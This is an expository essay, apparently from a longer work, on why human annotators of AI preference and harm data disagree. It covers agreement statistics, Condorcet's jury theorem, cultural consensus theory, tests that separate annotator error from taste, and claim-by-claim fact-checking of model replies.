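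Matching totals can also hide disagreement about individual items. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's data, had people sort a sample from the harmlessness part into unhelpful, harmful and acceptable, and then had 400 of the items annotated again. The counts were similar in both rounds: 184 and 183 items were unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, and 54 and 60 acceptable. But kappa was only 0.50, which with these counts means that roughly three items in ten changed category. In one of them, the AI system had declined to give its full support to the Black Lives Matter movement, saying it wanted the movement's aims pursued with more careful thinking and less confrontation. One annotator called this harmful and the other acceptable. The audit presents the stable totals as a sign of reliability. They are reassuring for estimating what share of the dataset is harmful, but they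 don't help to decide whether this particular reply is harmful.

### Three explanations of 72.6%

Even an agreement rate from a single, well-defined task would not show what the disagreement consists of. At least three quite different situations would produce the 72.6% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues observed. For simplicity, suppose that every question is a choice between two outputs, with no ties.

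**Error.** Every comparison has a correct answer, and each annotator independently finds it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting a to 0.726 gives p = 0.836. Each annotator is right about 84% of the time, and every disagreement contains a mistake. The equation also has the solution p = 0.164, because annotators who are wrong 84% of the time agree as often as annotators who are right 84% of the time.

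**Taste.** There is no correct answer. In each pair, 84% of annotators prefer one output and 16% prefer the other. Two annotators picked at random prefer the same output with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. The arithmetic is the same as for error, except that p is now the share of annotators with the more common preference.

**Coin flips.** In a share s of the comparisons, the better output is obvious and everybody picks it. In the rest, annotators have no view and choose at random, so they agree half the time:

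a = s + (1 − s) / 2

Here s is 0.452, so about 45% of the comparisons are clear and 55% are guesswork. The kappa calculated earlier for the same data is also 0.45. When two answers are equally common, s and kappa both equal 2a − 1, so kappa can be read as the share of clear items, but only if the coin-flip explanation is true.

Real data surely mix several kinds of annotator. Some misread, some have unusual tastes and some are bored, and many different proportions of these could produce 72.6%. The coin-flip model also oversimplifies how people without a firm view answer. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate harm from 0 to 100, and found that the half who applied their judgements more consistently gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistency only added random noise, the two halves should have had about the same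 average. The less consistent annotators were more lenient, so averaging over more annotators would not remove the effect. This doesn't establish that the lenient ratings are mistaken.

When three people choose between two options, the share of unanimous votes gives the same information as the rate at which pairs of people agree. Lv and colleagues report that their three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs of reports. On the rest, the experts split two to one, so exactly one of the three possible pairs of experts agreed. If the unanimous share is u, the agreement rate must therefore be u + (1 − u)/3. For 57.8%, that is 71.9%, close to the 71.4% they report. Neither figure shows whether the experts disagreed because of error, taste or random choice. Finding out takes other evidence, such as annotators' reasons or their answers to the same question a month later.

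Which explanation is true affects how much a model can still improve. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write scoring guides for reports, and the guides picked the report that most experts preferred in 65.68% of test pairs. The researchers call the experts' own agreement rate of 71.4% "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on such labels, and infer that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. This reasoning holds if the experts' disagreements are coin flips, since no model can predict the majority of three coin tosses more than half the time. It fails if they come from error or taste. If they come from error, an agreement rate of 71.4% implies that each expert is right 83% of the time and the majority of three is right 92% of the time. A model that always found the correct report would then match the majority label on 92% of pairs. If they come from taste, a model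 that always picked the report with the more common appeal would do equally well. In either case, the trained model could still gain about 26 percentage points, rather than six.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the annotators whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, nearly the same as the rate at which those annotators agreed with each other. That could be the highest accuracy possible, or the limit could be 11 points higher.

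### Researchers and crowdworkers

The 63% in Anthropic's data needs a different equation, because the two people came from different groups. Assume again that every comparison has a correct answer, that researchers find it with probability r and crowdworkers with probability c, and that their errors are independent. Then

agreement = rc + (1 − r)(1 − c)

If crowdworkers agree with researchers 63% of the time and researchers are never wrong, crowdworkers are right 63% of the time. That figure rises to about 66% if researchers are right 90% of the time, and to about 83% if researchers are right only 70% of the time.

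| Researchers right | Crowdworkers right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 75.5% | 75.5% |
| 70% | 83% |

Swapping r and c leaves the equation unchanged, so the agreement rate can't show which group is the better judge. Anyone who reads 63% as the crowdworkers' accuracy has assumed that the researchers are always right, as in the top row. Stiennon and colleagues make this assumption openly when they "assess labeler accuracy" by comparing an annotator's preferred summary with the one the researchers prefer.

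In the published figures, researchers agree with each other 73% of the time, and annotators agree with researchers 77% of the time. If the researchers' rate comes from each being right 84% of the time, the annotators must be right about 90% of the time, which would make them more accurate than the researchers assessing them. The margins of error are wide enough for the two groups to be equally accurate, but even then the researchers would be wrong in about one case in eight, and each of those cases would count against an annotator who had chosen correctly. If choosing between summaries is partly a matter of taste, the test also measures whether annotators share the researchers' tastes.

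### What a majority vote adds

Under the error explanation, developers can get better labels by asking more people. The French mathematician Condorcet published the reason in 1785. His jury theorem concerns an odd number n of voters who choose between two answers, and it assumes that:

- one of the answers is correct,
- each voter is right with the same probability p,
- the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely, and
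- everyone votes for the answer they believe.

The probability that the majority is right is then

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right. If p is above one half, P is greater than p for three or more voters, and it approaches certainty as the number grows. If p is below one half, more voters make the majority worse, as with the card puzzle.

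If five annotators are each right 84% of the time, the probability that all five are right is 41.8%, that exactly four are right is 39.8%, and that exactly three are right is 15.2%. These add up to 96.8%, so a majority vote is wrong only about 3% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues provide a rough check on the error explanation. On comparisons that several annotators had judged, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. Annotators also agreed with each other 72% of the time. If the error explanation is right, each annotator was right about 83% of the time, and so were the researchers, since annotators agreed with them at the same rate. By Condorcet's formula, the majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and would match a researcher's choice 78% of the time, very close to the observed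 77%.

Random guessing alone doesn't explain this result. When everyone guesses on a comparison, the majority of three guesses is still a guess, so the vote would have agreed with the researchers no more than 72% of the time. But differences in taste explain the result as well as errors do. If 83% of people prefer one summary, three people usually include at least two who prefer it, and a researcher probably prefers it too. The vote is then a better guide to which summary is more popular, but the theorem's conclusion about the correct summary doesn't apply, because the theorem assumes that one summary is correct.

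Bai and colleagues found something similar with a reward model they trained to predict crowdworkers' choices. The largest version agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model trained on many people's labels works a little like a vote, since one person's mistakes or odd tastes have little influence on it.

Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poor agreement rates did not make the reward model more accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than omitting them. These results fit the theorem, since even a voter who is right 60% of the time adds some information. They would also fit if the dissenting annotators had a minority taste that some of the people in the test data shared.

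### When annotators make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose that one comparison in ten contains a trap that fools everybody, such as a false claim in confident prose, and that errors on the other comparisons are independent. Annotators always agree on the traps, so an overall agreement rate of 72.6% implies that each annotator is right on 81% of the rest. Each annotator is then right on 73% of all comparisons, and the majority of five on 86%, compared with 84% and 97% if all errors were independent. Adding annotators cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%, because everyone gets the traps wrong.

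An observer who saw only the agreement rate could not tell shared mistakes from independent ones. Shared mistakes even make the annotators look better, because they count as perfect agreement. Bai and colleagues mention that their crowdworkers often preferred replies with links that didn't work, which may be a mistake of this sort.

The agreement rates of Ziegler and colleagues contain a sign of something shared. If every post had a single best summary, and people who missed it were equally likely to pick any of the other three, one could predict how often a researcher and an annotator should agree. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, 36 points above chance, and two annotators agreed 46% of the time, 21 points above chance. The rate between the groups should exceed chance by the geometric mean of these:

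25% + √(36% × 21%) ≈ 52%

The observed rate for summaries was 38%, with a margin of five points, so the calculated rate is far outside that range. For choosing the happiest continuation, the same calculation gives 47%, and the observed rate was 44%. Those two figures are compatible with each question having one correct answer that the researchers found more reliably than the annotators did. For summaries, the annotators shared something that the researchers lacked.

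Ziegler and colleagues suspected that annotators were taking a shortcut by looking mainly for copied text. The instructions told annotators to choose accurate, useful summaries and didn't mention copying. The model trained on their choices learned to lift whole sentences from the text, and annotators strongly preferred its summaries to those written by people. They also preferred a summary that was just the text's first three sentences. The researchers point out that copying is easy to spot, so an annotator who mainly looks for it can work fast.

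The researchers checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts and found that the copying model's were accurate for 26, compared with 8 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Annotators who took the shortcut of favouring copied sentences were therefore often favouring true ones. They may have neglected the rest of the question, which would be a shared error in Condorcet's sense, or they may have thought accuracy more important than the researchers did, which would not.

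### Inferring an answer key from agreement

Quality control in the same project may have encouraged shared habits. The contractor, Scale AI, collected items on which several trusted annotators had chosen the same output and treated that output as the correct answer. It mixed these items with the real work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. A freelancer with good judgement but different priorities could fail this test.

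Cultural consensus theory offers a more careful way to build a key like this. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder set it out in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists who want to learn what a community believes without knowing in advance which informants are well informed. The central idea is that people who know the shared answers tend to agree with each other, while people who guess agree only by chance. The method estimates how much each person knows from the pattern of agreement, then uses those estimates to work out the answers.

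For a yes/no question, each informant i either knows the shared answer, with probability D_i, or guesses. Romney, Weller and Batchelder call D_i the informant's competence. If informants i and j both know the answer, they match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. Their agreement rate is therefore

M_ij = D_i·D_j + (1 − D_i·D_j) / 2

and it follows that D_i·D_j = 2·M_ij − 1.

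If Ann and Ben agree on 77% of the questions, Ann and Cal on 72.5%, and Ben and Cal on 65%, the products of their competences are 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30. Multiplying the two products that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.54 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Ben's is 0.6 and Cal's is 0.5. With lucky guesses included, Ann gives the shared answer 95% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 75%.

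When Ann answers yes to a question and Ben and Cal answer no, a majority vote records a no. If the correct answer is yes, Ann is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.0475. If it is no, Ann is wrong and the other two are right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.03. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 19 to 12 in favour of yes, so the method chooses yes, although nobody gave it any correct answers to check Ann against.

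The calculation assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that informants answer independently of each other once the key is fixed, and that each informant's competence is the same for every question. The data can partly test the first assumption. If a community contains two camps with different beliefs, the agreement rates will usually show two patterns, and a statistical technique called factor analysis can detect the second, but only if the sample includes both camps.

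The key contains the answers that the group shares. One of the original applications dealt with beliefs about illness among women in a Guatemalan city, including which diseases are contagious. The key would still have been correct if all the women were wrong about whether measles is contagious, because it was meant to describe their beliefs. "Competence" means knowledge of what the group believes, so a doctor who disagreed with a popular error would receive a low score.

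The answer key is only as good as the beliefs the annotators share. If nearly all of them wrongly think that silver melts at 1,064 °C, the method will put that figure in the key and give the lowest score to the annotator who looked up the right one. If they are choosing between replies about necklaces, the method may still produce a key, but a person's competence score will then measure how closely their taste matches the group's. Applied to the Reddit summaries, the method would probably rate annotators highly for preferring copied sentences. Adding the researchers' answers might reveal a second pattern, but the method couldn't show which group understood what makes a good summary.

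## How to tell a mistake from a difference of standard

Suppose Ann and Ben compare two replies about melting down a silver necklace. One reply is friendly and gives silver's melting point as 1,064 °C, and the other is curt and gives the correct 962 °C. Ann picks the friendly reply and Ben picks the curt one. Ann may have overlooked the wrong figure. She may have noticed it and still preferred the friendly reply. Or she may have taken "better" to mean "more pleasant to read", while Ben took it to mean "more accurate".

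The two labels on file are the same in all three cases. A developer who wants to know what happened has to change something and see whether the answers change. Five tests can help:

| Test | If Ann made a mistake | If it is her taste | If she read the question differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her again a month later | She changes a slip, but repeats a false belief | She gives the same answer | She gives the same answer if she reads the question the same way |
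| Give her time, evidence or training | She corrects her answer | She keeps her answer | She keeps it until somebody clarifies the question |
| Let her discuss it with Ben | Ben can show her the error | Both keep their answers | They agree once they settle what the question means |
| Plant a defect and ask whether she saw it | She missed it | She saw it and still liked the reply better | She saw it and thought it irrelevant |
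| Compare groups of annotators | Mistakes are scattered, unless a group shares a false belief | Groups with different tastes differ steadily | Groups with different habits of reading differ steadily |

In practice the results are less tidy, because tastes change and people sometimes give in to a colleague.

### Asking the same person twice

Having annotators judge the same outputs again, after they have forgotten their first answers, separates passing causes of disagreement from lasting ones. Suppose the InstructGPT annotators, who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, had done this. If their disagreements came from random slips or from guessing on unclear comparisons, each annotator would match her own earlier answers about 73% of the time, as often as she matched a colleague's. If the disagreements came from settled tastes, she would match her own answers nearly 100% of the time.

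A high rate of agreement between an annotator's first and second labels wouldn't show that the labels were right. Someone who firmly believes that silver melts at 1,064 °C will approve the wrong reply both times.

The same person can answer the same question differently at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave essentially random answers to some of them. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies, they found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

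Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator had no real preference. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases suggested inattention or confusion, and one suggested a real but unsettled opinion. These counts cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, and the researchers inferred the causes without asking the annotators.

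Some of the cases could be classified differently. One annotator gave 89 points and then 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as the annotator having no preference, but if the annotator was judging accuracy, the 15 was a mistake.

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared PluriHarms harm ratings for requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of the 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%, though the comparisons come from only three pairs of prompts. One annotator gave the maximum of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a more technically worded request for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording. But an annotator who didn't understand the technical version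 could give the same ratings, and the paper acknowledges elsewhere that annotators may lack the expertise to judge questions about reactors.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The average rating rose because the inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. A harm label can therefore depend a good deal on who stays in the sample, but the flips don't show that the new labels are correct. Removing people at random would also flip some close votes. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 also has little room to be inconsistent, which may be part of why consistent annotators looked stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting annotators improves reward models.

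Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by hiring certain kinds of people. They have to measure it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a project with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

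This test is easy to run, but it can't detect an unclear question. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass and still disagree with each other.

### Giving more time, evidence or expertise

More time should help annotators correct slips. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to decide whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The researchers gave them written definitions and had an answer key for 25 of the sentences. One group of 24 people later reconsidered their labels without learning what anyone else had chosen, and their accuracy did not detectably improve. With so few people, the study could have missed a small improvement.

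Time alone can't help someone who lacks the necessary knowledge. In the same experiment, other crowdworkers discussed their disagreements in small groups and named the causes. When they said a case needed more expertise, any agreement they reached was less likely to be correct. The developer then needs to bring in an expert or give annotators a reference work. If two annotators disagree about a dose of medicine and then agree after reading the same entry in a pharmacology handbook, their disagreement was probably about the facts.

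Experts also disagree with each other. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues describe low agreement as typical in expert fields that rely partly on subjective criteria. So when experts disagree, the developer still has to find out whether the case is difficult or the criterion is partly subjective.

Training can also raise agreement without teaching annotators any facts. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' annotators may just have learned to imitate the researchers' taste in summaries. Higher agreement after training is stronger evidence that annotators were making mistakes before if something other than the trainers' opinion confirms the new answers.

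### Letting annotators discuss

The main part of Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment tested which disagreements 316 crowdworkers could settle by talking. Some judged the sentences about people and places, and others judged whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic, without a formal definition of sarcasm. The researchers chose reviews that had split an earlier panel three to two.

The researchers formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups exchanged written arguments under pseudonyms in two rounds. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or declared the case "irresolvable", and picked reasons for the disagreement from a list. Some people dropped out, which left 206 groups of three and 102 pairs. A case counted as resolved if every remaining member chose the same label.

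Groups were less likely to resolve a case when their members blamed personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. In the fitted statistical model, a group with a 50% chance of resolving its case when nobody blames personal taste would have about a 10% chance if everyone blamed it and nothing else changed. The same comparison gives about 19% for either a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence.

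This is roughly what would happen if discussion resolved mistakes but not other differences. But members gave these reasons after the discussion, along with their final answers, so some may have blamed taste only because they had failed to agree.

Groups discussing sarcasm and groups discussing places did not differ significantly in how often they settled their disagreements. Some disagreements about sarcasm were easy to settle. One crowdworker wrote that they reread the review and realized the whole thing was a joke. The definitions helped some groups with the sentences about places, but others remained divided. Discussion is therefore more useful for diagnosing particular disagreements than for deciding whether a whole type of task has correct answers.

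People who agree after a discussion may merely have conformed. A dissenter facing two opponents might give in to be polite or to finish sooner. The crowdworkers also had a financial reason to agree, since the researchers offered a bonus of $0.50 when everyone in a group chose the correct answer.

Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether seeing the majority's answer was enough to improve people's answers. They showed another 26 people how others had answered but gave them no chance to talk, and these people did not detectably improve. Those who discussed the sentences became significantly more accurate by the answer key, compared with both their own first answers and the people who only saw others' labels, so the arguments seem to have helped.

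Second, they looked at groups that had started two to one. About half the time, these ended with the original majority's answer. This is some evidence that dissenters didn't routinely give in, but it is limited because the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved as well as those the dissenter won. Groups of three also resolved fewer cases than pairs did, though we would expect them to resolve more if outnumbered people usually gave in.

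The accuracy check resolves the objection only for sentences with an answer key. The sarcasm task had none, so when a group agreed that a review was sarcastic, nobody could check whether the dissenter had recognized the sarcasm or just given in. The group might also have agreed on a definition of sarcasm during the discussion. That would have made the question clearer, and neither side would necessarily have been wrong at the start.

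### Planting a known defect

A developer can test annotators by planting an error in one of two otherwise identical replies. The developer could copy a correct reply about silver and change only the melting point, from 962 °C to 1,064 °C. If an annotator prefers the altered copy, the developer can ask her separately which reply contains a false figure. If she can't say, she missed the error. If she identifies the false figure and still prefers the altered copy, she is using a different standard or has some other reason for her choice.

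Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, built pairs of this kind from simulated conversations between customers and AI agents. They instructed an agent to perform the same task at two of three levels (bad, acceptable and good). The criteria were friendliness, clear communication and whether the agent solved the customer's problem. For friendliness, they might tell the agent to be cold in one conversation and warm in the other. The conversation with the better instruction was the intended winner.

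Six people then judged 150 of the pairs, with three votes on each. The majority picked the intended winner in 73% of them. Chang and colleagues also had two AI judges compare the conversations and discard every pair in which either judge preferred the intended loser. In the remaining 104 pairs, the human majority picked the intended winner 85% of the time.

The 73% isn't the annotators' accuracy, because the agents may not have behaved as instructed. An agent told to be unhelpful may have solved the problem anyway, and one told to be warm may have sounded fake. The human majority chose the intended winner in only 14 of the 36 pairs that the first AI judge rejected. In many of those pairs, the defect probably didn't appear. The 85% is easier to interpret, but the AI judges had removed pairs that looked wrong to them, and these judges may share some people's tastes or mistakes.

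Whether a label is a mistake or reflects a different standard depends on how well the defect can be checked. Anyone can verify that a reply gives the wrong melting point for silver. People may also be able to verify whether an agent solved a customer's problem, for instance by checking whether it rebooked the flight. But if a developer instructs an agent to be cold and most people find it friendly, the developer has little basis for insisting that they are wrong.

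### Looking for stable differences between groups

If the same groups of annotators keep disagreeing in the same way, random slips are an unlikely explanation. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study by Sanjay Kairam and Jeffrey Heer in which crowdworkers marked entities in texts. Some workers consistently interpreted the categories broadly and others narrowly, and both interpretations were valid. In such a case, a majority vote mostly shows which group is larger.

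Psychologists use a method called differential item functioning to find test questions that people from different groups answer differently even when they are alike in the quality the test is supposed to measure. Suppose nurses and programmers rate most medical replies alike, but nurses give much lower helpfulness ratings to replies that recommend seeing a doctor without saying how soon. The wording of the question may mean something different to each group, or the nurses may know about a danger that the programmers have missed.

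If the programmers change their ratings after learning about the danger, the groups disagreed because the programmers hadn't known about it. If they don't, the developer can ask both groups what they took "helpful" to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators for this purpose.

A stable difference can also come from something other than taste. A whole group can share a false belief about silver, and Ziegler and colleagues' annotators may have shared a shortcut when they favoured summaries with copied sentences.

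### Ten reasons for choosing different replies

Most preference datasets contain no repeat questions, discussions or planted defects, so researchers have to infer the causes of disagreement from the replies. Zhang and colleagues did this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the individual annotations from each dataset. These included high-disagreement samples that the HelpSteer2 team had left out of its public release.

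HelpSteer2's annotators scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two replies, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, but left out pairs where everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging.

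They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to about 160%:

| Cause | Example of what divided annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Whether "Pretend you are a postgresql server" calls for a description or a database prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | A long or a short answer about gold and silver necklaces | 38% | 44% |
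| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or call it impossible | 4% | 4% |
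| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to reject the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | An unsuitable method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". The figures for length, format and taste support this to some extent. But the last row counts pairs in which annotators seemed to disagree because of an error in a reply, not pairs in which an annotator made a mistake. An annotator who missed a false statement that another noticed made a mistake, but if both noticed it and disagreed about how serious it was, perhaps neither did. Annotators can also make mistakes on pairs in the other rows, for example by misreading a long reply or clicking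 the wrong button.

The gap between 14% and 24% also overstates how much the datasets differ, because these are shares of diverging pairs and MultiPref has more of those. Errors in replies contributed to disagreement in about 5.5% of all pairs in MultiPref (39% × 14%) and 5.8% in HelpSteer2 (24% × 24%). The shares for safety and refusals depend on the prompts, and MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which were likely to provoke refusals.

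More seriously, the researchers assigned the causes themselves, without having the annotators' own reasons. They could easily see that one reply was seven times as long as another, but length may not be why Ann preferred it. False statements are harder to find, so the researchers may have noticed differences in length more reliably than errors. And if an annotator had no preference and picked at random, her choice would look like a taste for long or short replies.

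Three of the researchers checked the list by independently assigning causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. The categories are usable, but even people who know them well disagree about how to apply them. With so few pairs, each share could also be off by several percentage points.

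Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict the spread of scores for each reply as well as the average. The best of these models could pick out which of two pairs of replies from MultiPref had strongly divided annotators 62% of the time, when only one of the pairs had. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A developer could use a model that predicts spread to decide when to pay for asking annotators again or having them discuss their answers, but the predicted spread doesn't distinguish error from taste.

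### Whether disagreement is signal or noise

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty call it a myth that disagreement between annotators is always bad. Disagreement can show that a sentence is vague or ambiguous, and an AI model may benefit from learning this. Barbara Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for cases where annotators have good reasons to choose different labels.

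On the other side, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued in *Noise* (2021) that human judgement contains a lot of unwanted variability. When two judges give very different sentences for the same crime, or one doctor gives two diagnoses from the same scan, they see the difference as a fault to reduce. Ghafouri and colleagues' greeting, which was rated 10, 50 and 100, fits this view well.

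The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept unresolved differences in matters of taste, so they needn't object if two people like different necklaces. Neither side has to treat a misclick as a valuable perspective. The difficult cases are those where it is unclear whether people should agree.

In natural language inference, annotators decide whether one statement follows from another ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). ChaosNLI collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items and found that disagreement persisted on most of them. That disagreement could still be noise, because 100 people who are guessing will be about as divided as four. To find out whether annotators stand by their labels, researchers have to ask the same people again later.

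In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators with training in computational linguistics all labelled the same 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. *VariErr NLI* counts a label as an error if everyone who chose it for an item later rejected their own explanation.

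In one item, the premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". Four annotators judged whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two chose neutral because the premise gives only a lower price, and all four later accepted their explanations. Another chose entailment, but all four later rejected that explanation, including the person who wrote it. The fourth chose contradiction because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". That annotator later rejected this explanation, although two of the others accepted it.

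The annotators gave the 500 items a total of 878 labels, counting each label once per item no matter how many people chose it. By the researchers' definition, 129 of these, or 15%, were errors. At least one person who had chosen each of the other 749 still supported it, which leaves an average of about 1.5 valid labels per item. Since an item can have no more than three labels, at least 125 items must have kept more than one. Removing the errors raised Krippendorff's alpha, adapted for items with several labels, from 0.35 to 0.50, which still leaves plenty of disagreement.

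So the same dataset contained many mistakes and many differences that the annotators were willing to defend a month later. The exact proportions wouldn't apply to ordinary data, because the items in ChaosNLI were chosen for having divided earlier annotators. The definition of an error is also open to question, because annotators saw the others' explanations before judging their own. Some may have changed their minds because they learned something, and others to conform. Annotators can also stand by a mistake. For 92 explanations of the label "neutral", most of the other annotators rejected the explanation but the annotator who wrote it did not. Either that annotator was wrong and didn't realize it, or the annotators had different ideas of what "neutral" means. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the two rounds to estimate such lasting differences between annotators separately from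 the difficulty of each item.

The dataset also lets us test the common assumption that an unpopular label is probably a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI crowdworkers had chosen them. Among the 100 least popular labels, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random selection. Ranking the labels by how few of the other trained annotators had accepted the explanations for them put 47 errors in the top 100. Judgments of the explanations therefore identified errors better than a much larger number of votes did, but somebody still defended each of the other 53 labels.

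## Factual accuracy

"Does this reply contain a false statement?" has the clearest standard of any common annotation task, because people can look up whether most statements about the world are true. A label can therefore be wrong even if the annotator still stands by it a month later. To apply the standard, annotators have to look facts up and know enough to understand what they find. Otherwise, their labels reflect what they already believe and how convincing the reply sounds.

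### Checking a reply claim by claim

A long reply usually mixes true and false statements, and a single verdict on the whole reply doesn't show which are which. Researchers therefore split the reply into claims and check each one against sources.

Suppose a user asks how US presidential elections work. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a fluent but inaccurate answer to this question as a test item, and Bai and colleagues reprint it. They call the inaccuracies subtle and don't list them, but a claim-by-claim check finds them quickly:

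| Claim in the reply | Verdict | What sources give |
|---|---|---|
| Electors choose the president and vice-president | Supported | The same |
| Each state has as many electors as members of the House of Representatives | False | House members plus two senators |
| There are 270 electors | False | 538 |
| In 48 states and Washington, D.C., the winner gets all the electoral votes | Supported | The same |
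| A candidate needs at least 250 electors | False | 270 |
| The system explains why American democracy is so often gridlocked | Unclear | No single source could confirm it |

Wei and colleagues automated this kind of check in *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024). In their method, called SAFE, a language model works through four steps:

1. It splits the reply into individual claims.
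2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the Electoral College".
3. It sets aside claims that have no bearing on the user's question.
4. It searches the web for each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it.

A person can follow the same steps, but the steps leave some room for judgement. For example, the election reply adds that 250 electors is nearly all of them. One checker might treat this as part of the claim about 250 electors, while another might count it as a separate error.

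An unsupported claim isn't always false. *FactAlign* (2024) follows the SAFE procedure but looks claims up in Wikipedia instead of Google. The two versions' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. A true claim about a village mayor may count as unsupported because Wikipedia has no article on him.

To compare whole replies, researchers have to turn the counts into a score. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, the measure used in *FactAlign* combines two quantities:

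precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims a reply needs to earn full marks for detail, and *FactAlign* sets it at 100. Suppose a short reply has 60 supported claims and 15 unsupported ones, and a long reply has 100 and 40. With K at 100, the short reply scores 0.69 and the long one 0.83. With K at 50, the short reply scores 0.89 and the long one still scores 0.83. Whether the sources support a claim is a matter of fact, but which reply is more factual overall depends partly on the researchers' choice of K.

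Wei and colleagues also compared SAFE with crowdworkers on about 16,000 claims. The two agreed 72% of the time, close to the rate for InstructGPT's annotators, but here the disagreements could be checked for who was right. The researchers examined a random 100 of them and sided with SAFE in 76. If that share holds for all the disagreements, the crowdworkers were wrong on about 21% of the claims (28% × 76%), plus any on which they and SAFE made the same mistake. A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers who built SAFE also decided who was right.

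### What annotators miss

Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only helpful and honest replies. The researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. The researchers describe these links as probably one of the simplest possible lies to debunk. Readers can't detect this shared mistake from the project's 63% agreement rate.

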